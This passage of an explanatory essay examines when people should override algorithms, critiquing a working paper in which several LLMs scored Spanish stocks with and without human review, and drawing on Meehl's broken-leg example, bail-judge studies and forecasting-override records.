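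A more direct test is *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 shares in the main Spanish index. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and shorting the five lowest-scoring. The models scored the shares before the returns occurred, so they could not have remembered the returns.

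The simplest prompt asked only for scores. A structured prompt specified 12 measures, such as earnings growth and debt, and how to weight them. In the third version, the researchers checked the answers to the structured prompt for mistakes and questioned the model until it corrected them. They also ran versions that included companies' official filings. The table shows average monthly returns above the index. The information ratio is the average of these excess returns divided by their standard deviation.

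| Method | Excess return | Information ratio | Excess return with filings | Information ratio with filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.4% | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.20 |
| Structured prompt | 2.2% | 0.58 | 1.7% | 0.44 |
| Structured prompt, then human review | 3.0% | 0.68 | 2.0% | 0.37 |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that human oversight remains essential, but their design does not isolate its contribution. The reviewed version had both a person and extra rounds of prompting, and a model told to check its own work several times might have made some of the same corrections. A fair comparison would give both versions the same number of rounds and involve a person in only one. The review could also continue after the first trading day of the month, so although the researchers used only earlier information, they could have seen how prices were moving when they decided which answers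 to question.

The gain from review was also small, at 0.8 percentage points a month, compared with standard errors of about 1 to 1.6 points for the returns of the four reviewed portfolios. The paper does not test the difference between reviewed and unreviewed returns. Review did not increase the share of stocks that the models correctly predicted would beat or trail the index, which was 57.9% before review and 57.1% after. With filings included, the reviewed portfolios had a lower information ratio than the unreviewed ones. This was also true without DeepSeek, so that model's trouble with long documents does not explain it.

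In one error, a model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of the travel technology firm Amadeus IT Group. Another model calculated a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct answer was 0.56. Some treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign, although the researchers scored it as a sign that the share was cheap. A person can check for all of these errors using a source or a formula, without judging whether an investment story is plausible. But the paper does not count the errors or report how many the reviewers missed, so it gives no hit rate for the review.

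### When a broken leg justifies an override

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are too rare to have been among its inputs.

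Merchants who heard from manufacturers about a new part, and hotline workers who had listened to an alarming call, had information about the particular decision that the algorithm lacked and that was strongly related to the outcome. An analyst reviewing a trading signal might similarly know that a new accounting rule will change the meaning of a ratio next year, or that a data supplier has admitted filling in old figures after the fact.

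The weaker bail judges had plenty of private information, but this was not enough because they reacted to things that predicted little. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a local football team's result can affect judges' decisions. Similarly, a reviewer who has just seen one signal lose money may become too suspicious of the next similar one.

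Analysts need stronger evidence to override a more accurate algorithm. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding a yes-or-no decision helps only when the algorithm is more likely to be wrong than right. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, so a fact justifies an override only if it is more than four times as likely to turn up when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right.

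In the earlier example, a statistical hurdle of 1.96 left slightly more spurious signals than genuine ones, so even weak evidence could justify rejecting a signal. A hurdle of 3 left about eight genuine signals for every spurious one, so a reviewer would need evidence at least eight times as likely for a spurious signal as for a genuine one to justify rejecting it. Discovering that the code used tomorrow's prices would easily meet that standard. An unconvincing economic explanation probably would not, because people often fail to think of good explanations for genuine signals.

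People who override an algorithm rarely estimate such a ratio, but a firm could do so from its own records if reviewers wrote down a reason for every override. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. With good records, a firm could pool all its reviewers' overrides by type of reason, such as a data error, a change in regulation or a weak explanation. It would learn which reasons to trust long before it had enough cases to judge any one reviewer.
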